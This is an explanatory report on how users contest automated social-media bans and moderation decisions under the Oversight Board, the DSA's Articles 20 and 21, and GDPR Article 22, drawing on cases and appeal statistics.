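On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on a permanent account ban for the first time. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Its owner had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, along with slurs and other posts that broke Meta's rules.

The Board upheld the ban and criticised Meta for acting too late. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The first review led Meta to remove a different post about her, and only a second review identified the threats. This delay was the opposite mistake to banning Hanson, and it left a third party in danger.

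The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Most came from users who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Some reported that strangers had taken over their accounts before the ban, and many were frustrated that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), one user, Levi Beers, describes his ban as part of a pattern of automated decisions without meaningful human review. The comments show that Hanson's and Ault's complaints are not isolated, but they can't show how common wrongful bans are, because people who write to the Board are not a random sample of banned users.

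The Board responded with principles for Meta and other platforms. Banned users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal and still see the platform's explanation of the ban. Platforms should prioritise human review in edge cases, especially where someone can lose their whole account over one violation. The Board does not consider an appeal effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process, expecting different results".

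The principle on written reasons would have helped Rodney, who could have pointed to the logins from Seattle and Singapore. The principle on edge cases is weaker, because someone or something has to identify them. If software sorts the appeals and classifies Ruth's pottery shop as a scam with high confidence, it will treat her appeal as routine.

One submission to the Board proposes a rule that largely avoids this problem. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend mandatory human review before Meta permanently bans any established account that a person runs. They exclude mass-produced accounts, because one person with a script can create hundreds per second and each human review is expensive. Hanson, Ault and Rodney would presumably all have qualified for review. The rule would cost Meta more than reviewing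 only edge cases, and Meta would have to suspend dangerous accounts while they awaited review.

Skeadas and colleagues also want platforms to publish their AI error rates and how often they reverse decisions. The Board's list of figures for platforms to publish includes the number of bans under each rule but not the share of appeals that succeed. That share would be useful, though it would leave out wrongly banned users who never managed to appeal.

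The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, although it expects to make some in later account cases. It also upheld the ban, so Meta had nothing to reverse. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) reports that Meta said it would respond in two months, apparently to the Board's criticisms. Without formal recommendations to accept or reject, Meta could keep that response general. Banned users can't press Meta further by bringing their own cases, because the Board's current rules don't allow it to hear them.

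### Google's mistaken ban

Google's software also bans legitimate users. In late November 2026, Google locked the software developer Noah Dunnagan out of his account, including his email, his photos and Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. Google's message suggested that a computer program or bot might have created the account. Ammon News' *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake* reports that senior people at Google noticed the case after he posted about it on X and restored his access.

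Google explained Dunnagan's ban more fully than Meta explained Ault's. It called the ban a mistake, attributed it to an automated scanning system, and said it was rolling out improvements. It also said that people who actually break the rules of Antigravity or its Gemini AI service lose access to those services before losing their whole Google account. This is more proportionate than Instagram's approach, because a mistaken first penalty would not affect the user's email and photos. The policy did not help Dunnagan, who lost the whole account at once.

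Google lets banned users appeal, but users on the forum Hacker News describe the process as largely automated and unclear. Dunnagan got his account back after his public complaint reached senior staff, and Hanson and Rodney got theirs back after a newspaper asked about them, but most banned users have neither kind of help.

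## Digital Services Act, Article 20: appeals to the platform

Article 20 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires online platforms to hear appeals from users in the EU and forbids them to leave the decision to software alone. Camille Hanson had this right when Meta banned her in Portugal, but Jasmine Ault in Toronto did not. Lawyers disagree about how much a person must do in deciding an appeal. The law has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to most others since February 2024, though the smallest companies are exempt from Article 20.

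### The rule, paragraph by paragraph

| Paragraph | What the platform must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let users, and anyone who reported a post, complain online and free of charge for at least six months | Whether it must keep a banned account's contents for that long |
| 2 | Count the six months from the day it tells the person about the decision | How a user can prove that no notice arrived |
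| 3 | Make the system easy to use, and let people send precise complaints with proper support | How much evidence a form must accept |
| 4 | Handle complaints promptly, carefully and without discrimination, and reverse wrong decisions without undue delay | How many days count as prompt |
| 5 | Send a reasoned answer, and mention independent dispute bodies and other remedies | How detailed the reasons must be |
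| 6 | Have qualified staff supervise the decisions, and not rely on software alone | Whether a person must look at each complaint |

Paragraph 1 covers decisions about removing or hiding a post, closing or suspending an account, withdrawing the service, and stopping a user from earning money on the platform. The platform must have made the decision in response to a report, or because it considered something illegal or against its terms. Most account recovery is excluded because it involves neither. If a site wrongly rejects Ruth's proof of identity, or sends her reset link to a stranger, it hasn't judged anything she posted, so she probably can't use Article 20 to challenge either mistake. She would have to report what the stranger posts from her account and complain if the site leaves it up.

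Article 20 gives users six months to complain but sets no fixed deadline for the platform to respond. A platform could also delete the account before the six months end. One banned user wrote that Meta gave 30 days' notice before deleting an account. If Meta did that in the EU, someone could file a valid complaint in the third month and have nothing left to recover. Paragraph 1 requires an "effective" complaint system, which arguably means keeping the account's contents until the six months are over, but none of the article's six paragraphs mentions storage.

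Paragraph 4 can help even a user whose account broke a rule. The platform must reverse its decision if the material was acceptable or if the complaint shows that the user's conduct doesn't justify the penalty. An account owner in Athenia Rodney's position could admit that the posts were illegal but show that hackers wrote them.

### Complaints about posts the platform leaves up

Under Article 20, someone who reports a post may complain if the platform leaves it up, on the same terms as a user whose post it took down. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman stress that the rule is broad, covering everything from closing an account to hiding one comment, as well as decisions not to act.

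When a platform leaves a threatening post online, the decision is a grant to the post's author and harms the person threatened, who has no ban to appeal. In the Oversight Board's first account case, a journalist got Meta to review the threats against her by complaining to employees she knew. A journalist in the EU without such contacts could report the images, wait for Meta's decision, and file a complaint under Article 20 if Meta left them up.

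The right belongs only to people who sent a report, so it does nothing for a victim who hasn't seen the post. When a platform upholds a reporter's complaint and deletes the post, it also decides against the post's author, who can presumably complain in turn. A platform that let software uphold every complaint would be deleting other people's posts on demand. Griffin and Stallman expect some groups to coordinate their reports and manipulate the complaint system. Under Article 23, a platform must suspend the handling of complaints from anyone who often sends plainly unfounded ones, after a warning.

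### Software may make the first decision

Enarsson (2025) compares EU moderation rules in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?* and concludes that the DSA requires human review of a moderation decision only once a user contests it. She quotes an entry from the Commission's public database of moderation decisions in which TikTok reported that software had both detected a hate speech violation and decided the case.

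Article 17 requires a platform that restricts a post or an account to give the user clear and specific reasons, including which rule it applied, which facts it relied on and whether it used software. The duty to a person who reports a post is shorter. Under Article 16, the platform must tell them what it decided and how to challenge the decision.

Users who aren't told why they were penalized have to guess what to argue in an appeal. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, found that Meta often tells users only that they broke "a" policy. Meta told her that it gives reasons as the DSA requires. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost his Facebook account and with it two linked Instagram accounts. The email he received about the Facebook account gave no specific reason. When he clicked the link to appeal,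 he read that Meta was examining his documents, though he hadn't sent any.

His experience seems to be common in Germany. The national DSA regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025 and opened 26 proceedings, according to its annual report. The most common complaints were about restrictions on accounts and services without proper justification.

Article 12 adds a right to contact the platform by means that do "not solely rely on automated tools". This lets a user reach a person, but that person may not be able to help. Ann Austin, who runs the arts platform PRAZZLE Arts from Hamburg, told Ströbele Romero that she paid for Meta Verified just to reach a human. She reached an employee once, but the employee couldn't help her.

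### Does a person have to look at every complaint?

Paragraph 6 requires the platform to decide complaints under the "supervision" of staff with suitable qualifications, and it forbids the platform to leave those decisions to software alone. Some readers take this to mean that a person must look at every complaint, while others think staff need only supervise the software and check samples of its decisions.

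Griffin and Stallman defend the second view, arguing that "supervision" can include a higher-level role than examining each case. They also cite Recital 58, part of the DSA's explanatory introduction, under which complaint-handling systems should be "subject to human review where automated means are used". Grammatically, the human review applies to the systems, and the recital does not mention reviewing each complaint.

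The wording of paragraph 6 favours the stricter view, and a recital can help to interpret that wording but can't override it. The paragraph applies to the decisions in paragraph 5, which are the platform's answers to individual complainants. If software rejects Ruth's complaint and no employee ever sees it, that decision looks solely automated, even if an employee checked someone else's complaint. The second part of paragraph 6 would also add very little if supervising the system were enough to satisfy both parts.

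Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Enarsson treats the DSA's human review as its counterpart. The UK regulator doesn't count a system's engineers as influencing a particular outcome. By the same reasoning, an expert who improves the software after reading other people's complaints wouldn't count either. Judges could still treat the two laws differently. In 2025 Enarsson found that the EU's Court of Justice had given no clear guidance on the DSA, though national courts had begun to hear cases, including one that X lost in the Netherlands.

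On the text alone, the stricter view seems more likely to be right. But "supervision" does suggest that the person needn't do all the work. Software could collect the evidence and propose an answer, as long as an employee could reject the proposal in each case.

The practical argument for sampling is better than the textual one. Griffin and Stallman note that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and they doubt that any workforce could review every decision users contest. Moderators already work to strict quotas. With more cases to clear, they would probably approve whatever the software recommended, which is called automation bias. A smaller, better-paid team could study a representative sample, find out why the software misclassifies news about terrorism as terrorist recruitment, and correct it, which would also help users who never complain.

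How impractical full review would be depends mainly on how many people complain. If users contested one in a thousand of those YouTube removals, they would file about 1.2 million complaints in three months. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 120 full-time employees. If users contested one in a hundred, YouTube would need about 1,200. Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's moderation workforce at 15,000, so even the larger number is conceivable for a company of that size. But three minutes is a short time to judge a banned business account, and the calculation doesn't address the concern about rubber-stamping.

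Random sampling can miss rare cases. Suppose one complaint in 10,000 comes from an owner whose account was hacked and used to post illegal images. A random sample of 1,000 complaints would have only about a 10% chance of including one. The experts could judge every sampled complaint correctly and never learn that the software rejects all these owners' complaints. They could include more complaints about hacking in the sample, but only once somebody knew to look for them.

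Griffin and Stallman largely concede the point for bans. They would let anyone who loses all access to a platform appeal to a human representative, with narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts, and they want a proper exchange with that person, not a quick glance. Skeadas and colleagues proposed something close to this to the Oversight Board. The advice is good, but Griffin and Stallman present it as a design suggestion. If they read paragraph 6 correctly, a platform could ignore the suggestion, check only a sample of its ban appeals, and perhaps still comply.

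### An appeal rejected within minutes

Suppose a platform bans Ruth, who lives in Dublin, and rejects her appeal four minutes after she sends it. If a person must look at every complaint, the rejection is lawful only if a qualified employee examined hers in those four minutes. That is barely believable for a ten-year-old account, as it was in Jasmine Ault's case, so the speed would be good evidence of a breach.

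If supervision is enough, the four minutes aren't evidence of a violation, because software would be fast even when well supervised. Ruth can't find out how many ban appeals the staff check, how often they disagree with the software, or whether the platform changes anything when they do, so a regulator would have to.

The other paragraphs apply in either case, and a breach of them may be easier to prove. The platform must give Ruth a reasoned answer and tell her about independent dispute bodies. If Meta told Camille Hanson only that she could not request another review, it broke paragraph 5 whether a person or a program rejected her appeal. Rejecting a complaint without considering the evidence in it is also hard to call diligent.

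An appeal that succeeds within minutes raises the same question, because paragraph 6 applies to every decision on a complaint. Read strictly, it would stop software from restoring Ruth's account by itself. That delay seems pointless if the ban was an obvious mistake, and Ruth is unlikely to sue over getting her account back. The requirement makes more sense when the successful complaint came from someone who wanted another person's post removed, or when the restored account belongs to a fraudster.

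### What platforms must publish about complaints

Article 15 requires platforms to publish how many complaints they received, how they decided them, the median time they took and how many decisions they reversed, but nobody outside a platform can see who handled a particular complaint. Enarsson notes that platforms must also assess the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation and describe the training and support they give moderators. In its first DSA reports, from 2023, Meta explained that users could appeal but did not make clear whether people or software decided the appeals.

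The median time could give some evidence of compliance with paragraph 6 if platforms reported it separately for ban appeals. A median for all complaints would be much less informative, because quick decisions about comments could hide slow ones about bans. Even a long median doesn't prove human review, since a complaint can wait in a queue for days before software rejects it.

The share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure how often a platform wrongly removes posts. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 10,000 of the authors complain, and it restores 3,000 posts. The overturn rate is 30%, but the platform has reversed only 0.3% of its removals. The true error rate could be higher than 0.3%, because some wronged authors may not have complained and the platform may have wrongly rejected complaints from others. A low overturn rate can result from good first decisions or from poor review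 of appeals.

An outside opinion helps tell these apart. Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that hear disputes with platforms, disagreed with the platforms in more than 1,700 cases. Like the comments sent to the Oversight Board, those cases are not a random sample.

### The Commission's case against Meta

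The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, and it opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. In October 2025, it took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

It had found that users could neither explain why they were appealing nor supply evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). For instance, they couldn't attach a document to show that a Facebook page was theirs (Ströbele Romero, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, 2026). Even a conscientious employee reviewing such an appeal would have little information beyond what Meta already had when it made the first decision.

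Meta offered to change its forms, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made the offer legally binding. Meta has four months, until the end of March 2027, to make the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. It will add a text box to its appeals and let users attach up to three files. It will also cut the clicks needed to reach the form for reporting illegal content from between 11 and 20 to two, and stop urging people to consult a lawyer first. The simpler form should help people who want to contest a decision to leave a post up, because they have to finish a report before they can appeal.

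Meta avoided a fine by making these commitments. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that ending the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings. The Commission had no proceedings open on Meta's moderation or complaint routes.

The new form does not resolve the dispute over paragraph 6. Martha Dimitratou's organisation Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them from EU countries. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who examines the files users attach and what part software plays. She also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Ströbele Romero had already asked Meta in October whether it guaranteed human oversight of appeals, and Meta did not answer.

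The text box may improve appeals even if no person reads it. A current language model can interpret an explanation and compare it with an attached document, so it could clear some users who had no way to make their case on the old form. The decision would still be solely automated, and therefore unlawful if the stricter view of paragraph 6 is right.

Three days after accepting the commitments, the European Commission accused Meta of the opposite mistake in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). It said Meta had let millions of scam advertisements run, which users in the EU had seen billions of times, and had not given people adequate tools for reporting them. The Commission suggested checking who advertisers are and giving human reviewers better training and resources. If it confirms its preliminary findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide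 annual turnover.

The advertising case is based on Meta's duty to assess and reduce the risks its services create. The Commission can use that duty to act against a false grant before any user has complained, which Article 20 doesn't allow. But enforcing this duty can't give an individual victim a decision on a particular advertisement, so someone who spots a scam still needs a working report form and an appeal.

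### The Irish investigation of X

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, also enforces the DSA, and many large platforms have their European headquarters in Dublin. It has been investigating X since December 2025, according to The Irish Times' *X accuses Coimisiún na Meán of ‘kicking the can down the road’* (2026). X went to court and argued, among other things, that the regulator had unlawfully referred information to its supervisory team.

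The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026) reports that in October the High Court rejected X's challenge to the way the regulator deals with users' complaints. *Elon Musk fails in second challenge against Irish media watchdog investigation protocols* (2026), also in The Irish Times, reports that a judge refused another application in December. Both disputes were about the regulator's powers and procedures, so the rulings don't establish that X's own appeals break Article 20, though they remove two obstacles to finding out.

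## Digital Services Act, Article 21: appeals to an independent body

Article 21 of the DSA lets users in the EU take a dispute with an online platform to an independent organisation without going to court. That organisation can disagree with the platform's decision but can't force the platform to change it. When Meta told Camille Hanson in Portugal that she could not request another review, she could still have asked one of these organisations to review the decision.

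### Certification, fees and deadlines

An organisation that wants to hear disputes applies for certification to the regulator in its own EU country. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the organisation must be independent of both platforms and users, have relevant expertise, and pay its members the same whatever they decide. Certification lasts up to five years and is valid across the EU, though the regulator can revoke it. Users can choose any body that covers their platform and language. There were eleven certified bodies by September 2026, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026).

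Users can dispute a ban, the removal of a post, or a platform's decision to leave up a post they reported. They don't have to complain to the platform first, and they can still go to court.

A body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a page by the Czech regulator CTU. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. The body can charge the platform a reasonable fee, up to the cost of the procedure, and a platform that loses pays all the fees.

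The platform must engage with the body in good faith. The bodies take this to include supplying evidence and considering the decision, but the platform can do both and still reject the decision. Sullivan and colleagues explain that lawmakers made the decisions non-binding because experts feared that binding ones would privatise the judicial system.

### A photograph removed from Facebook

Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and several other services. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Czech photographer of artistic nudes who submitted a dispute in December 2025 after Facebook removed one of the photos.

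A user starts by creating an account on Appeals Centre Europe's website and filling in a form. An early version of the centre's *Rules of Procedure* allowed a supporting statement of up to 3,500 characters. Staff then check whether they can take the case. In the year to March 2026, they accepted disputes about removals and suspensions from the previous six months and about posts that platforms had left up. They excluded hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright and child sexual abuse material. These exclusions would probably have ruled out someone in Athenia Rodney's position, because hackers had used her account to break child safety rules.

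If the case is eligible, the centre asks the platform for the content and gives it 30 days to respond. A case reviewer then compares the content with the platform's rules. The centre does not decide whether a post is legal. Under the centre's early rules, a user could lose because the post broke a different platform rule from the one the platform had cited. Appeals Centre Europe's *Challenge Decisions on Social Media. Human Review Guaranteed* promises a decision "made by people, not machines", a clearer commitment than Article 20's requirement that staff supervise a platform's own appeals.

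The centre disagreed with the removal because the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. It recommended restoring the photo for users over 18. Meta restored it in March 2026, about three months after the photographer filed the dispute. The centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision.

### What the reviewers found in a year

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The monthly number of eligible disputes rose ninefold, from 177 to 1,595, partly because the centre began covering Instagram in May 2025 and account suspensions in June. Campaign groups also submitted many disputes in March 2026.

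Reviewers saw the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. The table gives the overturn rates for reported hate speech that platforms left up and for content they removed.

| Platform | Hate speech left up | Content removed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 83% of 291 decisions | 49% of 83 |
| Instagram | 74% of 565 | 47% of 167 |
| Facebook | 61% of 385 | 55% of 341 |
| YouTube | 58% of 192 | No separate figure |
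| Overall | 70% of 1,433 | 52% of nearly 600 |

As with internal appeals, these overturn rates do not measure how often platforms make mistakes. Three campaign groups from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium submitted about half of the posts the centre reviewed that platforms had left up.

The results also differ by subject. For restricted goods, such as drugs and weapons, the centre overturned 65% of removals but none of 19 decisions to leave a post up. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave a post up. This suggests that platforms are too strict about restricted goods and too lenient about hate speech, though 19 cases is a very small sample. Much of the hate speech that the Slovak group reported had escaped the platforms' automated filters or had never been assessed. Thomas Hughes, the centre's chief executive, also blamed limited language expertise and users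 who replace slurs with symbols, according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*.

More recent figures are higher. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, a period that overlaps the earlier one by six months. Reviewers saw the content in nearly 5,000 decisions and overturned the platform in 74% of them, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The rise from 59% may reflect a change in the mix of disputes rather than worse decisions by platforms. The centre began accepting scam disputes only in December 2025, and its reviewers found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 reported scams that platforms had left up.

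### Suspended accounts and default decisions

The centre has been much less useful to people who lost their accounts. By the end of March 2026, users had sent it more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, and more than 5,000 were eligible. Platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of those cases. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2%.

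If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre can make a *default decision*, which goes in the user's favour because the evidence is missing. In a decision on the merits, by contrast, a reviewer examines the content and judges whether the platform applied its rules correctly. If Ruth receives a default decision, she wins her dispute, but neither she nor the platform learns whether the ban was a mistake.

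Under Article 21, a platform can withhold the evidence, lose, and still leave the account closed. It may owe a fee, and a regulator may eventually question its good faith, but the immediate consequences are small. A court, by contrast, can enforce a default judgment, which gives the other side a reason to appear.

Default decisions made up 7,378 of the centre's roughly 10,300 decisions that year, and around 5,000 of them concerned suspensions. Counting default decisions together with decisions on the merits would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%. In the few suspension cases where reviewers saw the content, they overturned 35%, so many users who won by default might have lost a full review. But platforms may have supplied the cases that were easiest to find or defend, so the 35% may not apply to the cases decided by default.

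Platforms give several reasons for withholding content. Some told the centre that they couldn't find it, even though the user had supplied all the agreed details. Others sent only the profile's short biography, or argued that a ban for repeated violations falls outside Article 21. Hughes told Courthouse News that platforms often cite "operational limitations". In 2025, YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, according to Black Belt News Network. YouTube and the centre later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first content.

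The centre's request may be part of the problem. Hughes (2026) explains in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the centre asks for the account's last piece of content that was subject to a moderation decision within the centre's scope. But most of the eligible suspensions were for alleged violations of account policies, which can concern who runs an account as well as what they post. If a platform bans Ruth because it thinks her pottery shop is fake, a photo of a bowl won't show whether the shop is real. The reviewer would need login records or proof of her identity.

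Article 21 currently provides a better check on what platforms allow than on whom they ban, because posts that are still online are easier to review. If the platform sends nothing, the reviewer can open the user's link to the post. But only the platform may still hold a deleted post or the records of a closed account. As a result, the centre reviewed about 2,160 posts that platforms had left up, but fewer than 750 removed posts and suspended accounts.

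### Do platforms carry out the decisions?

Appeals Centre Europe often doesn't know what happens after it issues a decision. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaign groups and disagreed with the platform in 68% of them, but it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. In the other cases, the platforms rejected the decision or didn't respond. After a Champions League football match, the centre reviewed 20 racist comments on Instagram and recommended removing all of them, but several stayed up.

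User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, has better records. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms ultimately handled the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases. The rate was almost 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta.

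Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they all have an interest in the system's success. But User Rights measured TikTok and Meta in the same way, so that interest doesn't explain the large gap between them. Non-binding decisions can help users when a platform cooperates, but someone with a dispute against Meta is unlikely to get a post or account back this way.

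Some disputes end before the independent body decides them. User Rights forwards the user's explanation to the platform, which can then correct its own mistake. Platforms settled 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases this way, though the rate was over half at one platform and around 2% at another. At the Central European Appeals Hub, a body in Slovakia, platforms settled 16 of 165 cases this way.

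Hughes argues that non-binding decisions still matter because they reveal patterns in platforms' mistakes. The DSA also lists implementing these decisions as one way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create. The Commission could use the centre's figures as evidence against a platform that ignores most decisions, but that would come too late to help a banned user whose customers have already gone elsewhere.

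### Who should pay?

Sullivan and colleagues object that the fee system rewards quantity over quality. They report that all eleven bodies are free for users and that platforms pay even when they win. They work with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group of platforms on these disputes, so their account reflects the platforms' view. It is also not quite complete, because Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which launched that September to hear disputes about illegal content, says it charges platforms only for decisions against them.

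A laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec influenced the DSA. In a game that imitated content moderation, access to an outside dispute body made the provider's decisions more accurate. But complainants had to pay a fee, which they got back only if they won, and the outcome bound the provider. The final law made the fee optional and the decisions non-binding, so the experiment is weak evidence for the system the EU adopted.

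Competition then removed the fees that a few bodies had planned or charged. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never collected it. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator cut the fee to zero in March 2026. Users choose the body and platforms pay for it, so each body has a commercial reason to attract users, perhaps by deciding in their favour. The certification rules prevent reviewers' pay from depending on the outcome, but the organisation still has that incentive.

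Eder and colleagues reply that platforms can cut their bills by making better decisions. This is fair when a platform loses because it made a mistake, but not when it pays to defend a correct decision. A small refundable fee might discourage weak cases at little cost to most users. With a €5 fee, a campaign group that submits 1,000 disputes and wins 68% of them would pay €1,600 after refunds. Even €5 could deter someone who has just lost their income with their account, so the scheme would probably need a fee waiver.

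### Different bodies, different answers

User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. In cases where it needed the platform to supply restricted content, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, and users won nearly all of those. The European Commission reported that all bodies combined overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. These rates don't show which body is strictest, because each body hears different disputes and some of the figures don't separate defaults from decisions on the merits.

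The bodies also differ over which cases they accept and what information they get. Hungary's body rejected cases about suspensions after hacking because it couldn't identify a separate decision to challenge. Austria's body reported that a complicated process for connecting with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases. The technology industry association CCIA Europe called for a harmonised approach among national regulators in its *Recommendations on out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), published before most bodies had opened.

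Regulators, platforms and dispute bodies are now discussing common standards. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, completed by outside researchers in 2026, concludes that the system is working and still developing, but needs clearer rules, more consistent procedures and better cooperation. In December, the Commission opened a wider evaluation of the DSA that also covers these bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

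Appeals Centre Europe's origins are relevant to its independence. It started with a grant from the trust that runs the Meta-funded Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Hughes was the Board's founding director. However, the centre often disagrees with Meta, so there is little sign of favouritism, and Ireland's regulator had to be satisfied that the centre was financially independent before certifying it.

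### Few users know the bodies exist

The centre received 23 disputes on its first day in November 2024 and 128 on 28 May 2026, the day it published its second report. Hughes takes the growth as evidence that people use the service once they hear of it. But many still misunderstand what it covers. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) shows that about a third of disputes from November 2024 to August 2025 were eligible. In the year to March 2026, the share was still only about half.

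Platforms are best placed to tell users about the dispute bodies because they contact every user whose appeal they reject. Article 20 requires them to mention this option, but they have little financial reason to make it prominent. The dispute bodies asked TikTok for clearer information in July 2025, and TikTok said it expected to make changes by the end of the year. The bodies followed up in December and got no reply.

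## GDPR Article 22: the right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. It has applied since May 2018 to banks, employers, insurers and public offices as well as online platforms, and it usually lets the person affected ask for a human to reconsider. It does not distinguish between grants and refusals, although the EU directive it replaced did, as did a German rule on insurance claims that took effect alongside it. EU lawmakers are now rewriting the article, and the UK has already replaced its version.

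### From the decision to the safeguards

Suppose Ruth applies online for a €3,000 loan and the bank's software rejects her in two seconds. Article 22 applies if the decision was solely automated and had a legal or similarly significant effect on her. The courts have had to decide how much human influence takes a decision outside the article.

Europe's data protection authorities explained which effects count in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect, as does deciding whether someone is entitled to housing benefit. Losing access to credit, a job or health care can be similarly significant. So the refusal of Ruth's loan would qualify. A ban from her ten-year-old account probably would too, because it ends her contract with the platform and cuts off her pottery sales. The removal of a single photo probably wouldn't, so she would have to rely on the DSA to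 contest it.

A solely automated decision with such an effect is unlawful unless it falls under one of three exceptions.

| Exception | Example | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person | A bank's software decides on a loan | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view, and a right to contest the decision |
| EU or national law authorises it | A tax office's software issues an assessment | Whatever suitable measures that law lays down |
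| The person has given explicit consent | An applicant agrees to let software decide | The same three as for contracts |

Article 22 guarantees the three safeguards under every exception except the one for decisions authorised by law. Recital 71 of the GDPR suggests that they should apply in every case, but it can't override the article. Taxpayers can usually appeal under ordinary administrative law, so the gap may be small in practice. Still, Article 22's guarantee is weakest in dealings with the state, where people can't switch to another provider.

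If Ruth contests the bank's decision, she can explain that she missed two payments while she was in hospital, and someone with the authority to change the decision must consider this. Article 12 requires the bank to tell her within a month what it has done about her request, with two more months allowed if the case is complex. The DSA sets no such deadline for appeals to platforms.

Article 22 could also help banned users in the EU whose appeals fail within minutes. If software alone imposed the ban and the platform relies on its contract with the user, the platform must provide human intervention on request. Letting software reject the appeal would break that duty, regardless of how lawyers resolve the dispute over the DSA's rule on staff supervision. The user would first have to show that no person was involved in the ban. Articles 13 to 15 help a little, because they require organisations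 to disclose that they make such decisions and to give meaningful information about the logic behind them.

A stricter rule covers sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Automated decisions may be based on it only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards must be in place in either case.

Breaking these rules can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Article 22 with a fine of €825 million against Uber.

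### Does the article treat grants and refusals alike?

As worded, Article 22 covers approvals as well as refusals. It applies to any solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, and approving Ruth's loan has a legal effect just as refusing it does. The 2018 guidelines likewise list both receiving and being denied a social benefit as examples.

Directive 2016/680, which the EU adopted on the same day as the GDPR, supports this reading. It covers police and criminal justice authorities, and its rule on automated decisions refers to an "adverse legal effect". Lawmakers evidently could have limited Article 22 to unfavourable legal effects in the same way, but they left out the word "adverse".

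Recital 71 illustrates Article 22 with the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" and with online recruitment that involves no human. These examples probably reflect what lawmakers were worried about, but they don't limit the article to refusals.

Applying Article 22 to approvals makes little practical difference for most contracts. A bank that approves loans automatically needs an exception and will usually claim the one for contracts. It must also offer the three safeguards, which a satisfied borrower has no reason to use. The safeguards matter more if the software approves Ruth's loan at 19% interest when she should have been offered 7%, because she may well want to contest the rate.

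### Two rules that favour the satisfied applicant

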